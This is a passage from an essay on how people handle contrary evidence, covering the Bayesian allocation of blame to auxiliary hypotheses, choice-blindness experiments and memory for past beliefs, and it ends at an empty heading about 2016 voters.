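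*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) argues that probability theory does determine how to share out the blame. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.9 in a main belief and 0.6 in a side assumption, and the two are independent. The person then sees something that is impossible if both are true and equally likely in every other case. Bayes' rule removes the case in which both are true and scales up the probabilities of the other cases in proportion.

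| Main belief | Side assumption | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The main belief falls from 0.9 to 0.78 (0.36 ÷ 0.46), and the side assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.13 (0.06 ÷ 0.46). The observation refuted the two beliefs jointly, yet the main belief has lost 12 points and the side assumption 47. The philosopher Michael Strevens derived the general formula, in which s is the credence in the side assumption for someone who takes the main belief to be true:

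new credence in main belief = old credence × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − s × old credence)

If the person had been 0.95 sure of the side assumption, the main belief would have fallen to 0.31 and the side assumption only to 0.66. A main belief is therefore protected in this way only if the person is less sure of the side assumption than of the main belief.

A person who follows this rule exactly could easily seem to be refusing to learn. They might also misjudge themselves, because nearly all the change happened in a belief they were not thinking about. Someone in Le Verrier's position would remember discovering a planet but would not remember becoming slightly less sure of Newton.

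### When excuses come too easily

Le Verrier used the same method when Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory. He proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, and died convinced that it existed. Several astronomers reported seeing it. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without a new planet, which showed that this time the error was in Newton's theory.

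Both planets were ad hoc hypotheses, proposed specifically to deal with a contrary observation. Philosophers have long been suspicious of such hypotheses, because anyone who can invent them freely can save any belief. Karl Popper complained that another, which rescued the theory that light travels through an invisible "ether", "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment."

The calculation above favors the main belief because it treats the observation as just as likely if only the side assumption is false as if the main belief is false. But a side assumption can usually be false in many ways, most of which would not produce this particular observation. An unknown planet could have almost any size and orbit, and few of the possibilities would disturb Uranus in exactly the way astronomers had seen. If the observation is only a tenth as likely when just the side assumption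 is false as when the main belief is false, the 0.36 in the table becomes 0.036, and the probability of the main belief falls to 0.26 (0.036 ÷ 0.136).

People who make up explanations on the spot go wrong because they have already seen the observation and can pick the one version of events that fits it perfectly. The fit counts in that version's favor, but it is easy to forget that the version was unlikely beforehand.

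Gershman calls the generous premise the consistency assumption and gives two reasons to think that people's everyday theories tend to satisfy it. First, people expect few of the possible explanations to be at all likely. When experimenters asked people to think up rules that pick out some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, 83 percent of the rules covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer. Second, people expect causes to work reliably. Four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time concluded that something hidden was blocking it. If most explanations are very unlikely and the remaining ones make what happened nearly certain, treating a remaining explanation as a perfect fit introduces little error.

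This may be right about how people think, but someone who reasons correctly from the expectation that the world is tidy can still be wrong, because the world isn't tidy. The evidence is also mixed, since another experiment found that people preferred reliable causes but did not expect there to be only a few of them.

Gershman says that resistance to contrary evidence does not by itself show that people are irrational, and that whether they are in fact rational in this way is unresolved. He accepts that wishful reasoning, discussed in a later section, could explain many of the same findings. Almost any stubbornness also looks rational if the theorist may choose the person's starting credences after seeing how the person behaved, so the theory is at some risk of being unfalsifiable.

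Gershman's account can be tested in an experiment that sets people's side assumptions. In a 2018 experiment by Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues, people chose repeatedly between two mines that produced either gold or rocks. Some knew that a generous tycoon would sometimes secretly swap the contents of a mine for gold. Others knew that a bandit would sometimes swap them for rocks. A rock is better evidence about the mine in the tycoon's version, because the tycoon never leaves rocks. People learned more from rocks in that version than in the bandit's, as the account predicts.

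Research on stereotypes also supports the same conclusion. Weber and Crocker found in 1983 that people revised a stereotype more when the traits that contradicted it were spread across many members of a group than when they were concentrated in a few. It is easy to dismiss a few people as exceptions, but dismissing many requires an excuse for each.

### Choosing whatever fits

Experimenters can test how readily people invent excuses by giving them conflicting information and asking them to explain it. In *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024) repeated, with 119 people, a study by Kahneman and Tversky. Participants read a personality sketch of Tom W., an orderly and rather self-centred young man with little sympathy for others, and were told that a psychologist had written it from tests of uncertain validity.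 They then learned that Tom was training to teach children with disabilities.

Only 8 percent of the answers said that the sketch might be wrong, and 75 percent added something new to the story. One person thought that Tom "may have had some trouble growing up" and so wanted to help others. People blamed the original report more often in two other stories, in 42 percent of answers to one about social relations and 60 percent of answers to one about the physical world. Overall, people invented a side hypothesis in 52 percent of answers and gave up the original report in 37 percent.

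Some of this inventiveness is reasonable. A cold, tidy schoolboy can become a teacher, so the sketch and the career do not strictly contradict each other. Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 29 people read pairs of conflicting reports, with clear signs of how trustworthy each source was. In one story, an anonymous blog post accused a politician of corruption, and then a respected news outlet refuted it in detail. People could have resolved these conflicts by believing the better source, or by doubting both when both were poor. They still invented side hypotheses in 27 percent of cases, most often (11 cases out of 29) when a weak source came first and a strong one second, which should have been the easiest conflict to resolve.

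The team found no effect of credibility on how often people did this, but 29 people are too few to rule one out. The instructions also asked people to explain the discrepancy, which may have encouraged stories they would not otherwise have thought of.

Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, gave people competing explanations and studied how they chose between them. The 300 participants estimated the probability that a ball had come from bag A rather than bag B. Each bag held six balls, some purple and some orange, and the bags were equally likely. Two "robots" had each proposed a way of filling the bags, and the computer had picked one of the robots at random without saying which. Participants saw one ball. They also saw the correct answer under each robot's proposal, so they only had to decide how much weight to give each.

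In one version, Robot 1 put one purple ball in bag A and three in bag B, while Robot 2 put five in A and one in B.

| Ball drawn | Chance of A under Robot 1 | Chance of A under Robot 2 | Robot that makes the ball more likely | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 25% | 83% | Robot 2 | 60% |
| Orange | 63% | 17% | Robot 1 | 43% |

The correct answer takes both robots into account, because either could have filled the bags. A purple ball makes Robot 2 somewhat more likely but does not rule out Robot 1. The most common response, about 33 percent of all answers, was to rely entirely on the robot that better fitted the ball. Another 18 percent gave the robots equal weight, as if the ball were no evidence of which one had filled the bags, and 12 percent relied entirely on the robot that fitted worse. Only 8 percent were close to the Bayesian answer.

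Someone who always believes the better-fitting robot will put bag A at 83 percent after a purple ball and 63 percent after an orange one. They started at 50 percent, so they become more confident in bag A whichever colour they see. This breaks the rule from the bakery example, where the woman's possible later credences had to average out to her present one. Where Aina and Schneider had a participant's answers for both colours, the two answers moved in the same direction about half the time.

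Nobody in this experiment had a reason to prefer bag A. So people can find support for a belief in any result without wanting the belief to be true, as long as they have an explanation ready for each result. The best-fitting robot was still the most common choice in follow-up studies, even when a third robot offered the Bayesian answer. The participants chose between ready-made explanations, which if anything makes the result more worrying, because people who invent their own after the event will nearly always find one that fits it better than the belief they held before.

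### Does explaining help people revise?

In *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies* (2012), Williams, Walker and Lombrozo tested whether asking people to explain an anomaly stops them learning from it. They asked 275 adults to work out how a university ranked students from different courses. The university ranked students by how far they were above their course average, relative to how much scores on that course usually varied. For example, a student 4 points above average on a course where scores typically varied by 3 points would rank above a student 6 points above average on a course where they varied by 8.

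People tend to prefer simpler rules, such as ranking whoever has the higher mark first. Participants studied five ranked pairs of students for 90 seconds each. For some participants, one pair contradicted the simpler rules, and for others four did. Half had to explain each ranking in writing, and the rest wrote down whatever they were thinking.

When people saw four anomalies, those who explained the rankings learned more about the true rule than those who just wrote their thoughts. When people saw only one, explaining made no significant difference and, if anything, led to slightly worse results. Among people who were not explaining, seeing four anomalies instead of one did not help significantly. A single odd case seems easy to dismiss with a special excuse, while a person who has to explain four may find it simpler to look for a new rule. This interpretation is plausible, but Williams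 and colleagues have clear evidence only that explaining helps with many anomalies, not that it hurts with one.

The variety of anomalies matters as well as their number. In *Anomalous Evidence, Confidence Change, and Theory Change*, Hemmerich, Van Voorhis and Wiley (2015) measured people's confidence in their theories across three experiments. The more contrary evidence people saw, the more their confidence fell, and larger falls predicted theory change. Evidence of several types lowered confidence more than the same finding repeated, and led more people to change theories. Confidence also fell further when people were given an alternative theory that explained the anomalies.

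The earlier calculation shows why varied evidence should help. Suppose the person whose main belief fell to 0.78 had concluded that a thermometer was faulty. If the same thermometer gives the same odd reading the next day, the fault explains that reading too, and the main belief stays at 0.78. An anomaly from a different instrument needs a new explanation. If the person was also 0.6 sure of that instrument, the main belief falls to 0.59, and a third independent anomaly of this kind lowers it to 0.37. Repeating the same result can still be worthwhile when the suspected fault is a one-off slip, as it often is in a biology laboratory.

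Hemmerich and colleagues also found that people who kept their theory became less confident in it. So someone who explains away an anomaly may still have moved towards giving up the belief, although a record of which theory they held would show no change. The quality of the evidence also seems to matter. According to Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025), the psychologist Stephanie Anglin found that people are more open to changing their beliefs than earlier research suggested, if the evidence is high quality.

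### Why the surprise fades

Someone who was briefly taken aback may soon feel that nothing much happened. In *Explaining Away*, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) model how emotional reactions weaken. People pay attention to an event and react to it emotionally if it matters to them and they do not understand it. They then try to explain it. If they succeed, they think about it less often and react less strongly when they do. The event also comes to seem more predictable than it was, which is one source of hindsight bias.

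Wilson and Gilbert use "explain" to mean making sense of an event, whether or not the explanation is correct. If a tornado destroys two people's homes and surprises them both equally, the one who attributes it to God's will may have the weaker reaction. Similarly, a poor excuse for an anomaly could remove the feeling of surprise as well as the true explanation would. Yudkowsky stopped thinking about the chest pains once he had an explanation that satisfied him, while the growth pattern went on bothering the physicist because his explanation did not satisfy him.

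Uncertainty seems to prolong both good moods and distress. In one experiment, people watched an uplifting film about a real football player and then read two equally happy accounts of his later life. Some were then told which account was true, and the others only that one of the two was about a teammate. Five minutes later, the second group was in a better mood and reported having thought about the accounts more. In a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, those who learned that they probably had the gene were upset at first but were back to their usual level of well-being a year later. By then, people whose test was inconclusive were worse off than they were.

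The film experiment is the better evidence, because the two groups differed only in what they knew. The people with inconclusive test results still faced a possible threat to their lives, which could have kept them anxious even if they fully understood their situation. Both studies measured mood, one over minutes and the other over a year. Neither measured how long people stay surprised when a belief turns out to be false. It is reasonable to guess that the findings also apply to surprise, but testing this would require asking people how surprised they were before and after they found an explanation.

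## Do people miss a mismatch, or notice it and let it pass?

People can explain away an anomaly only if it has made some impression on them, and some anomalies don't seem to. Suppose the woman finds the bakery open one morning and asks for a rye loaf, but the baker hands her a wheat one, which she buys and takes home. She may never have compared the loaf with what she asked for. Or she may have seen that it was wheat but decided that she must have asked for the wrong thing, or that it wasn't worth a fuss. The next customer in the queue couldn't tell which of these had happened.

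If she registered the mismatch and let it pass, she could still say that evening that she had come home with the wrong bread, but if she never registered it, she would have nothing to remember. Psychologists use the term choice blindness for failing to report that an outcome is not the one that one chose. Because the term refers only to what people fail to report, it also includes cases of covert detection, in which bodily or behavioural signs show that a person registered the mismatch without reporting it.

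### Reasons that people make up

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people may have "little or no direct access to higher order cognitive processes" such as judging and choosing. In their best-known test, described in Vogel's *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (2024), they asked passers-by in a shopping mall to choose between pairs of stockings. People readily gave reasons for their choice, although all the pairs were identical.

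Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people give reasons for a choice, they usually rely on everyday theories about why someone would make it, rather than on a memory of how they decided. These explanations can be right, but only in the way that an onlooker's guess can be right. People claim less insight into simpler mental processes. When asked how they came up with their mother's name, for example, they tend to say that it just came to them.

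To test whether people have privileged access to the reasons for their own behaviour, researchers compared the reasons people gave with the guesses of observers who had only read a description of the situation. If people had such access, they should have been more accurate than the observers. According to *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), this research stalled because too many other things could influence both sets of answers. The experimenters also seldom had proof that a particular person's explanation was false.

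### Switching the card

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), an experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice.

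On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used a conjuring trick to hand over the face that the participant had rejected. The picture was out of sight for about two seconds. Participants who then explained why they had preferred that face were explaining a choice they had not made.

The 118 participants included in the analysis noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13 percent) on the spot. Switches they identified in an interview afterwards brought the total to at most 26 percent. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) gives the detection rates for each group.

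| Time to choose | Switches detected, at once or later | The same, leaving out trials after a person's first detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 5 seconds | 20% | 16.6% |
| No limit | 36% | 28% |

The last column matters because people who have caught one switch start looking for others. People also did not notice switches more often when the two faces were very different, though the researchers had expected them to.

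Most of the reasons people gave, such as the woman's nose or personality, could have applied to either face. A few clearly described the face the person had been handed instead of the one they had chosen. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say they preferred her because of her dark hair. Others described the face they had originally chosen, praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they now held.

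Independent raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between switched and ordinary trials. In the 2006 study, Johansson and colleagues collected explanations from another 80 people, who detected 27.5 percent of the switches. A computer analysis of their words also found very few differences. One participant explained a switched choice by saying "I like big eyes", which might be true.

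This is good evidence that people can produce convincing reasons for a choice they never made, but weaker evidence that they believed those reasons. Someone who noticed the switch and played along would also have to invent a reason, and might do it just as fluently.

### Silence and politeness

The psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected in a commentary on the 2006 paper that participants might suspect a mismatch but be unwilling to tell the experimenter. They also thought the choices were too unimportant for people to resist the switch. It may be easier to make up a reason for liking a face than to accept that one's own action went wrong.

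The 2005 experiment included a partial check for this. Afterwards, the experimenter asked participants what they thought of the study, whether they had found anything odd about it, and whether anything was strange about the pictures. The experimenter then asked those who still seemed to have noticed nothing whether they would notice if someone secretly switched the faces in a hypothetical experiment. Of the participants who had missed every switch, 84 percent said they would. Finally, the experimenter revealed the trick and asked whether participants had noticed anything like it.

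Johansson and colleagues replied to Moore and Haggard that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested by then were utterly surprised to learn about the switches. They had also set up a tasting stall in a supermarket, where shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then tried their favourite again after the experimenters had secretly swapped the contents of the containers. Even with jams as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than a fifth of the swaps immediately and fewer than half in all.

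The 84 percent figure is limited evidence that people missed the switch, because someone who had noticed it and kept quiet could still truthfully say that they would notice one. But the question also gave such a person an easy chance to admit having noticed. The surprise is better evidence, since anyone who had noticed would have to fake it, though the researchers report it only as an impression.

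### Guiding people back to the choice

Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that people could remember their choice if they tried to recall it in the right way. They repeated the card trick with 30 students, who could take as long as they liked to choose, and switched three of each student's choices. After two of these, the student turned the card over and explained the choice straight away, as in the original experiment. After the other, the card stayed face down while an interviewer questioned the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

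The interviewer began by asking the student to imagine being back at the moment of choosing, hearing the question and seeing the two pictures again. The interviewer then asked where the student saw the pictures now, how large they were, what the student had looked at first and next, and how the student knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked why, because that question tends to prompt justifications, and never mentioned any feature of the faces. Whenever the student drifted into generalities, the interviewer led them back to the moment of choosing. One student recalled two brunettes, the contrast between one woman's black hair and white skin, and the light falling on her face from the left.

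The student turned the card over only after that. Students detected the switch in 80 percent of the guided trials and 33 percent of the others. The 33 percent is a better comparison than the roughly 20 percent from the original experiment, because it comes from the same students under the same conditions.

| When the student detected the switch | Guided trials (25) | Other trials (48) |
|---|---|---|
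| On seeing the card | 8 | 5 |
| Clearly, but only at the end of the experiment | 9 | 4 |
| At the end, with less certainty | 3 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 32 |

Twelve of the 20 guided students who detected the switch did not mention it when they turned the card over. Nine of those 12 clearly identified the picture at the end, some before the trick was explained and the others with no prompting beyond the explanation. They may have noticed at the time and let it pass, or worked it out afterwards. So the 80 percent does not mean that guidance made most people object on the spot.

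Petitmengin and colleagues argue that on the unguided trials students still remembered their choice but had not consulted that memory. When asked why they chose a face, people comment on the one in front of them. If this is right, the students could have noticed the mismatch by comparing that face with the one they remembered. The timing supports this explanation, because the students who detected more switches had waited far longer to see the card.

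The interview may also have strengthened the memory through repeated rehearsal, or made students think that this choice mattered. The interviewer also knew which cards had been switched. Researchers can check the recordings to see whether anyone gave away details of the faces, but tone of voice is harder to check. The experiment therefore shows that people can often recover the memory they would need to notice a switch, but not that they had noticed anything before the interviewer helped them.

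A few students did not detect the switch even with guidance. They had tended to choose by the overall feeling a face gave them, whereas most of those who caught it had compared features and pictured one face while looking at the other. With so few failures, the pattern may be chance. But someone who remembers only that a woman seemed friendly has few details to compare with a photograph of a different friendly woman.

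### What the pupils reveal

Pupils widen when people are surprised, and people can't easily suppress this to be polite. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, used this to test whether people notice a mismatch without saying so. They asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs. On eight of the 30 trials, the computer then showed the photograph the person had rejected. A camera measured the person's pupils for the five seconds it was on screen, before the person explained the choice aloud.

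Participants spoke up about 185 of the 328 switches (56 percent). After the experiment, the researchers revealed the trick and gave them a sheet with all the pairs of photographs. Participants picked out 115 of the 138 switches they had clearly let pass without comment (83 percent). They wrongly picked about 3 percent of the pairs that the computer had not switched.

Ten participants never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who objected to some switches but not others said they had at first thought they had pressed the wrong key. One participant reacted to the first two switches with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for the choice anyway. Only 10 of the 41 participants objected to the first switch, but people became more likely to object as the experiment went on.

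Participants who picked out the switches afterwards may not have noticed them at the time, because by then they knew what had happened. Someone who remembered both the photograph they had chosen and the one they had explained could have compared the two for the first time while looking at the sheet. Stronger evidence comes from a question the researchers asked before revealing anything. They asked whether participants had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 said that the computer had shown them pictures they had not chosen.

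The second experiment, which used black-and-white photographs of women's faces like those in the original card trick, gave weaker evidence of covert detection. The 23 participants reported 60 percent of the switches. They later picked out only 20 of the 68 they had not reported, or 29 percent, and wrongly picked about 9 percent of the other pairs. Before learning about the trick, 11 of the 20 people who answered the question mentioned the switches. Grassi and colleagues calculate that people covertly detected 65.5 percent of the unreported switches across the two experiments, but most of those cases come from the colour photographs.

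They point out that unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, which would make the famous experiments a poor guide to how people treat choices they care about. That seems right, and they cite studies in which people did much better with familiar or important things. Children caught about 85 percent of the switches between chocolate brands they knew, and people caught nearly all the changes to their own answers about cheating and other misbehaviour. But if people missed a switch because they could not remember the face, they still missed it, so their weak memory is not evidence that they noticed the switch and let it pass.

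Participants' pupils were wider on switched trials than on ordinary ones, even when they kept quiet about the switch. The most informative trials are the switched ones that people neither mentioned nor picked out afterwards. Pupils widened on these trials in the experiment with faces, but not reliably in the experiment with colour photographs, which had only 16 such trials, from 11 people. Pupil size did not predict whether a person would speak up.

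A wider pupil shows that something in the person responded differently to the switched picture, but not that they were aware of the switch. In 2023, Philip Pärnamets and colleagues found similar widening on unreported switches, but attributed it to extra mental effort in people unaware that anything was wrong. Grassi and colleagues reply that the 2023 experiment included no memory test, so its unreported trials probably mixed switches people had noticed with ones they had missed.

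As with sweating in the Iowa gambling task, pupil widening can have more than one cause. A person whose pupils widen but who later remembers nothing may have registered the mismatch without awareness, or may have noticed it briefly and forgotten it.

### When people know about the trick

Another approach removes people's reasons for keeping quiet. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would spot the switches immediately if asked to look for them. Vogel tested this online with 200 people, who chose between pairs of faces and then saw the face they had supposedly chosen. Eight times, the face shown was the one they had turned down. They could reject it by pressing a button to say they had preferred the other face. Half of the participants knew about the switches in advance and had instructions to catch them.

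Participants who did not know about the switches missed 58 percent of them. Those who did know still missed 24 percent, so the original prediction was right about most switches but not all. The informed participants had no reason to keep quiet out of politeness or fear of spoiling the experiment, so their misses are hard to explain as switches they noticed but did not report. Some may have changed their minds about the faces, though, and others may have answered carelessly.

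The instructions both gave people permission to object and made them check, so the 34-point difference between the groups does not measure covert detection. Someone who would never have compared the face with their memory might do so after learning that some faces were wrong.

When participants chose between the same pairs again, they were also more likely to pick a face they had wrongly accepted as their choice, whether or not they had known about the switches. This suggests that many had really believed it was the face they preferred. Grassi and colleagues propose instead that people who barely cared which face they chose may have knowingly changed their minds when they saw the other.

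Brain scans provide limited evidence that people really do miss the mismatch. Vogel scanned 57 people during a similar task and found more activity in areas associated with reward, prediction and reasoning when they detected a switch, but no such increase when they failed to detect one. However, a scan can easily miss a weak response. Participants also showed extra activity while silently explaining choices they had not made, some of it in areas that help people keep track of memories. Vogel suggests that the brain may have been handling a conflict between the true memory and the false belief. If so, participants had partly registered the mismatch even though they accepted the outcome.

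People also sometimes report a mismatch when the outcome is what they chose. In another of Vogel's experiments, 80 people picked a face by dragging a cursor to it, and the computer sometimes forced the cursor off course. On some of these trials it also swapped the positions of the faces, so the cursor landed on the wrong side but on the face the person wanted. People rejected the face they had originally chosen on 59 percent of the trials with a swap, and they were very confident in doing so. An objection therefore does not always show that someone has compared the outcome with what they wanted.

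### Whom to blame for the mismatch

The woman with the wheat loaf could notice that the loaf does not match her memory and still reasonably conclude that her memory is wrong. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (Vogel, Johansson and Hall, 2022) sketches a model of choice blindness based on Bayes' rule, in which people weigh signs of a mismatch against their trust in what the experimenter shows them.

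Suppose a participant remembers choosing the other face. To use invented numbers, they would have this memory 5 percent of the time if the experimenter had returned the right card, and 95 percent of the time if the card were wrong. The memory therefore multiplies the odds that the card is wrong by 19.

| How often the experimenter returns a wrong card | Odds of a wrong card before consulting memory | Odds after | Credence that the card is wrong |
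|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1:999 | 19:999 | 0.02 |
| 1 time in 10 | 1:9 | 19:9 | 0.68 |

If the experimenter is reliable, the participant should think they have misremembered. They may feel briefly puzzled, accept the card and explain the choice sincerely. Bruner and Postman's students were in a similar position, since they had good reason to call a red spade black until they learned that such cards existed.

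Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested something like this in three experiments in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. Before or during the choices, they gave participants signs that the experimenters were competent or incompetent. People reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. In Vogel's online study, people who did not know about the switches were less likely to detect the first one if it came later, perhaps because a run of correct outcomes had built up their trust.

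Marchant and colleagues' result fits the Bayesian account, but also a social one. It is easier to tell a clumsy experimenter that something has gone wrong, so some of the extra reports may come from people who would have noticed the mismatch anyway. A clumsy experimenter might also make people look harder at the card. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how reliable the experimenter seems and let people report privately, after each trial, whether the picture was the one they chose.

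### Guessing right about something unseen

Research on vision has the same problem. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else, as when people watching a ball game miss a person in a gorilla suit. Researchers usually test for it by asking people whether they noticed anything unusual. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues also asked everyone, including those who said no, whether the unexpected object had been on the left or the right.

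In the first experiment, 107 of 374 people (29 percent) said they had noticed nothing unusual, yet 68 of those 107 (63.6 percent) chose the correct side. If all 107 had been guessing blindly, about half would have been right, and a result this good would occur well under one time in 100. So at least some of them had taken in something about the object.

A reviewer for the journal *eLife*, which published the paper with its reviews, estimated how many had some real information. Since 39 people chose the wrong side, about 39 must have chosen the right side by luck, which leaves 29 who had some real information. Counting those 29 as having noticed the object lowers the rate of inattentional blindness from 29 to 21 percent (78 ÷ 374). Similar corrections usually made less difference in the other four experiments. By this estimate, most of the people who said they noticed nothing had in fact noticed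 nothing.

Nartker and colleagues think awareness comes in degrees, so they object to sorting people into those who saw and those who did not. A person may have a faint impression of something on the left but answer "no" because it does not seem enough to count as noticing. In the terms Bang and Rahnev used for expectation, this person has some sensitivity to the object but a high criterion for saying yes.

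Another reviewer asked whether the correct guesses might not involve awareness. In masked priming experiments, an image appears so briefly, and is followed so closely by another, that people say they did not see it, but they still guess what it was more often than chance would predict. Guessing better than chance shows that information from the object influenced the guess, but not whether the person experienced the object, even faintly.

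Nartker and colleagues asked people how confident they were. Even those who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance. But 18 of them were also highly confident about which side the object had been on, and 14 of the 18 were right. Nartker and colleagues argue that these answers are consistent, since a person might be sure of having seen nothing and still be sure that anything there would have been on the left. The first reviewer suspected that these 18 people had misread the questions, and thought that without them the group would probably do no better than chance. Misreading seems the simpler explanation for an online experiment.

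The comparison with choice blindness is limited, because a participant holding the wrong photograph sees it perfectly well but may not notice that it differs from the one they remember choosing. The equivalent test would be to ask after every trial whether this was the face they had chosen. Johansson and colleagues accepted that it would probably have found more detections, but decided against it because they wanted to know what people notice when nothing has put them on guard. If someone at the bakery door asks the woman whether she has the bread she ordered, she will look in the bag, so her answer will not show whether she had already noticed a mismatch.

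## Do people remember that they were surprised or thought otherwise?

In 1973 the psychologists Goethals and Reckman asked high school students what they thought of busing, the policy of sending children to schools outside their own neighbourhoods so that black and white pupils would learn together. The students then discussed it in small groups with others who shared their view and one person, working for the experimenters, who argued strongly for the other side. The students tended to move towards that person's position. When Goethals and Reckman asked them to recall their original view, their answers were closer to their new view than to the one they had actually given.

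Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked whether the same thing happens with beliefs about matters of fact, unlike opinions on busing, which depend partly on what a person wants. They chose the claim that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child because students disagree about it and few know the research.

At the start of the semester, students at an American university rated the claim from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe) in an online survey that also contained unrelated questions. Wolfe and Williams invited back only those who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9, and 128 took part. Seven to 11 weeks after the survey, each student read a one-sided article of about 1,900 words on the research. The students were randomly assigned an article that either supported or contradicted their view.

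The students then took a break, answered questions about the article and rated the claim again. The experimenter collected that sheet, gave them another and asked them to circle the number they had chosen at the beginning of the semester. In a second experiment, another 117 students read the article on paper, as if studying for an exam, and listed the evidence for and against the claim.

The table gives the average ratings. Wolfe and Williams reversed the scores of students who believed in spanking, so that 1 is the most extreme version of each student's original view and 5 means "unsure".

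| Article | First rating | Rating after reading | First rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary, experiment 1 | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Supportive, experiment 1 | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Contrary, experiment 2 | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Supportive, experiment 2 | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read a contrary article changed their beliefs by 1.79 points, but the earlier belief they recalled was only 0.44 points from their new one. In the second, they changed by 1.74 points, and the remembered change was again 0.44. So they remembered about a quarter of the change. Students who understood the article better, or remembered more of it, were no better at recalling what they used to think.

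### Is it only forgetting?

Few people would remember for two months which number they had clicked in a survey, so many of these students had probably forgotten their first answer. Forgetting alone could produce much of this pattern. Wolfe and Williams had selected students with extreme ratings, so a student who had forgotten was likely to guess a number nearer the middle of the scale. The contrary article also moved students' beliefs towards the middle, so these guesses would look like memories that had shifted towards the new belief.

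Students who read a supportive article had just as long to forget their first rating, and in both experiments they misremembered it by an average of 0.42 points. Students who read a contrary article were wrong by 1.35 and 1.30 points. Forgetting and the selection of students with extreme views can therefore explain about a third of these students' error. The other two-thirds depended on having read something that changed their minds.

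Wolfe and Williams also found that students who changed their minds more made larger recall errors. After they controlled for the change in belief, which article a student had read made no further difference to these errors. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between the groups, because they calculated both the change and the error as differences from the same first rating. A student whose first rating happened to be unusually extreme would score high on both.

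Forgetting and bias are compatible. Someone who remembers their old answer doesn't need to guess it, so the bias can only affect people who have at least partly forgotten it.

Some students may also have had little to remember. Wolfe and Williams point out that most had no children and knew little about the research, so some may have made up their first rating on the spot. Someone who has defended a view in public for years might remember it much better.

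### Working out what one used to think

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people mostly reconstruct their old opinions. They start from what they think now and consider whether that kind of opinion tends to change. If they see no reason why it would have changed, they conclude that they have always held it. *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs* (Hessler, Simon and colleagues, 2014) quotes an earlier paper by Ross and Conway: "we fill in the gaps in memory by inferring what probably happened."

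Using one's present opinion to guess a past one is sensible. Suppose someone has forgotten their answers to 100 survey questions and has changed their mind about ten of them. If they give their present opinion every time, they will be right 90 times. But they will be wrong about the ten questions on which they changed their mind, so they won't notice those changes.

Ross's theory also covers cases in which people expect to have changed. Grady, Ditto and colleagues (2023), in *From Primary to Presidency*, note that people who have just been through a self-improvement programme are more willing to remember having been different. If memory were simply biased towards the present view, these people should also remember their past selves as similar to their present ones. By contrast, many people change their minds over the years about what medical treatment they would want if they became seriously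 ill, but most of them believe they have always wanted what they want now.

Another possible explanation, from Wolfe and Williams, is that people answer with whatever comes to mind most easily, which for their students was the article they had just read. This explanation and Ross's theory could both be true. Goethals and Reckman thought that people find it uncomfortable to have been inconsistent and adjust their memories to relieve the discomfort. Ross and Conway objected that people would first have to notice the inconsistency, and the students in these experiments often seem not to have. Another suggestion is that people want to look consistent to the experimenter. But Hessler and colleagues point out that students in such experiments have reason to think the experimenter is testing their memory, and so would want to get the answer right.

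Hessler and colleagues tested two of these ideas, that stating a new opinion overwrites the old one and that it commits people to the new one. Their students all read an article that contradicted their view on whether violence on television causes real violence. Some then rated that claim before recalling their earlier rating, and others recalled first. Under either idea, those who recalled first should have remembered their earlier rating better, but they did not.

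With a third group, an experimenter sat down with each student and, pretending to check the records, read out their earlier answers, including the one about television. These students then changed their beliefs less than the others. Hessler and colleagues took this as a sign that people want to appear consistent. The set-up probably encouraged that, since the student had just confirmed the old answer to someone's face. Hearing the old answer may also have reminded students of their reasons for it. On either explanation, forgetting an old view may make it easier to abandon.

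The bias is a problem for researchers who measure a change of mind by asking people about it. In some studies, people read arguments on both sides of a controversial question and then said they had become more convinced of the view they started with. When experimenters compared people's ratings before and after reading, they mostly did not find this shift. Wolfe and Williams suggest that some of the reported shift came from people misremembering what they had thought before.

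### Voters in 2016

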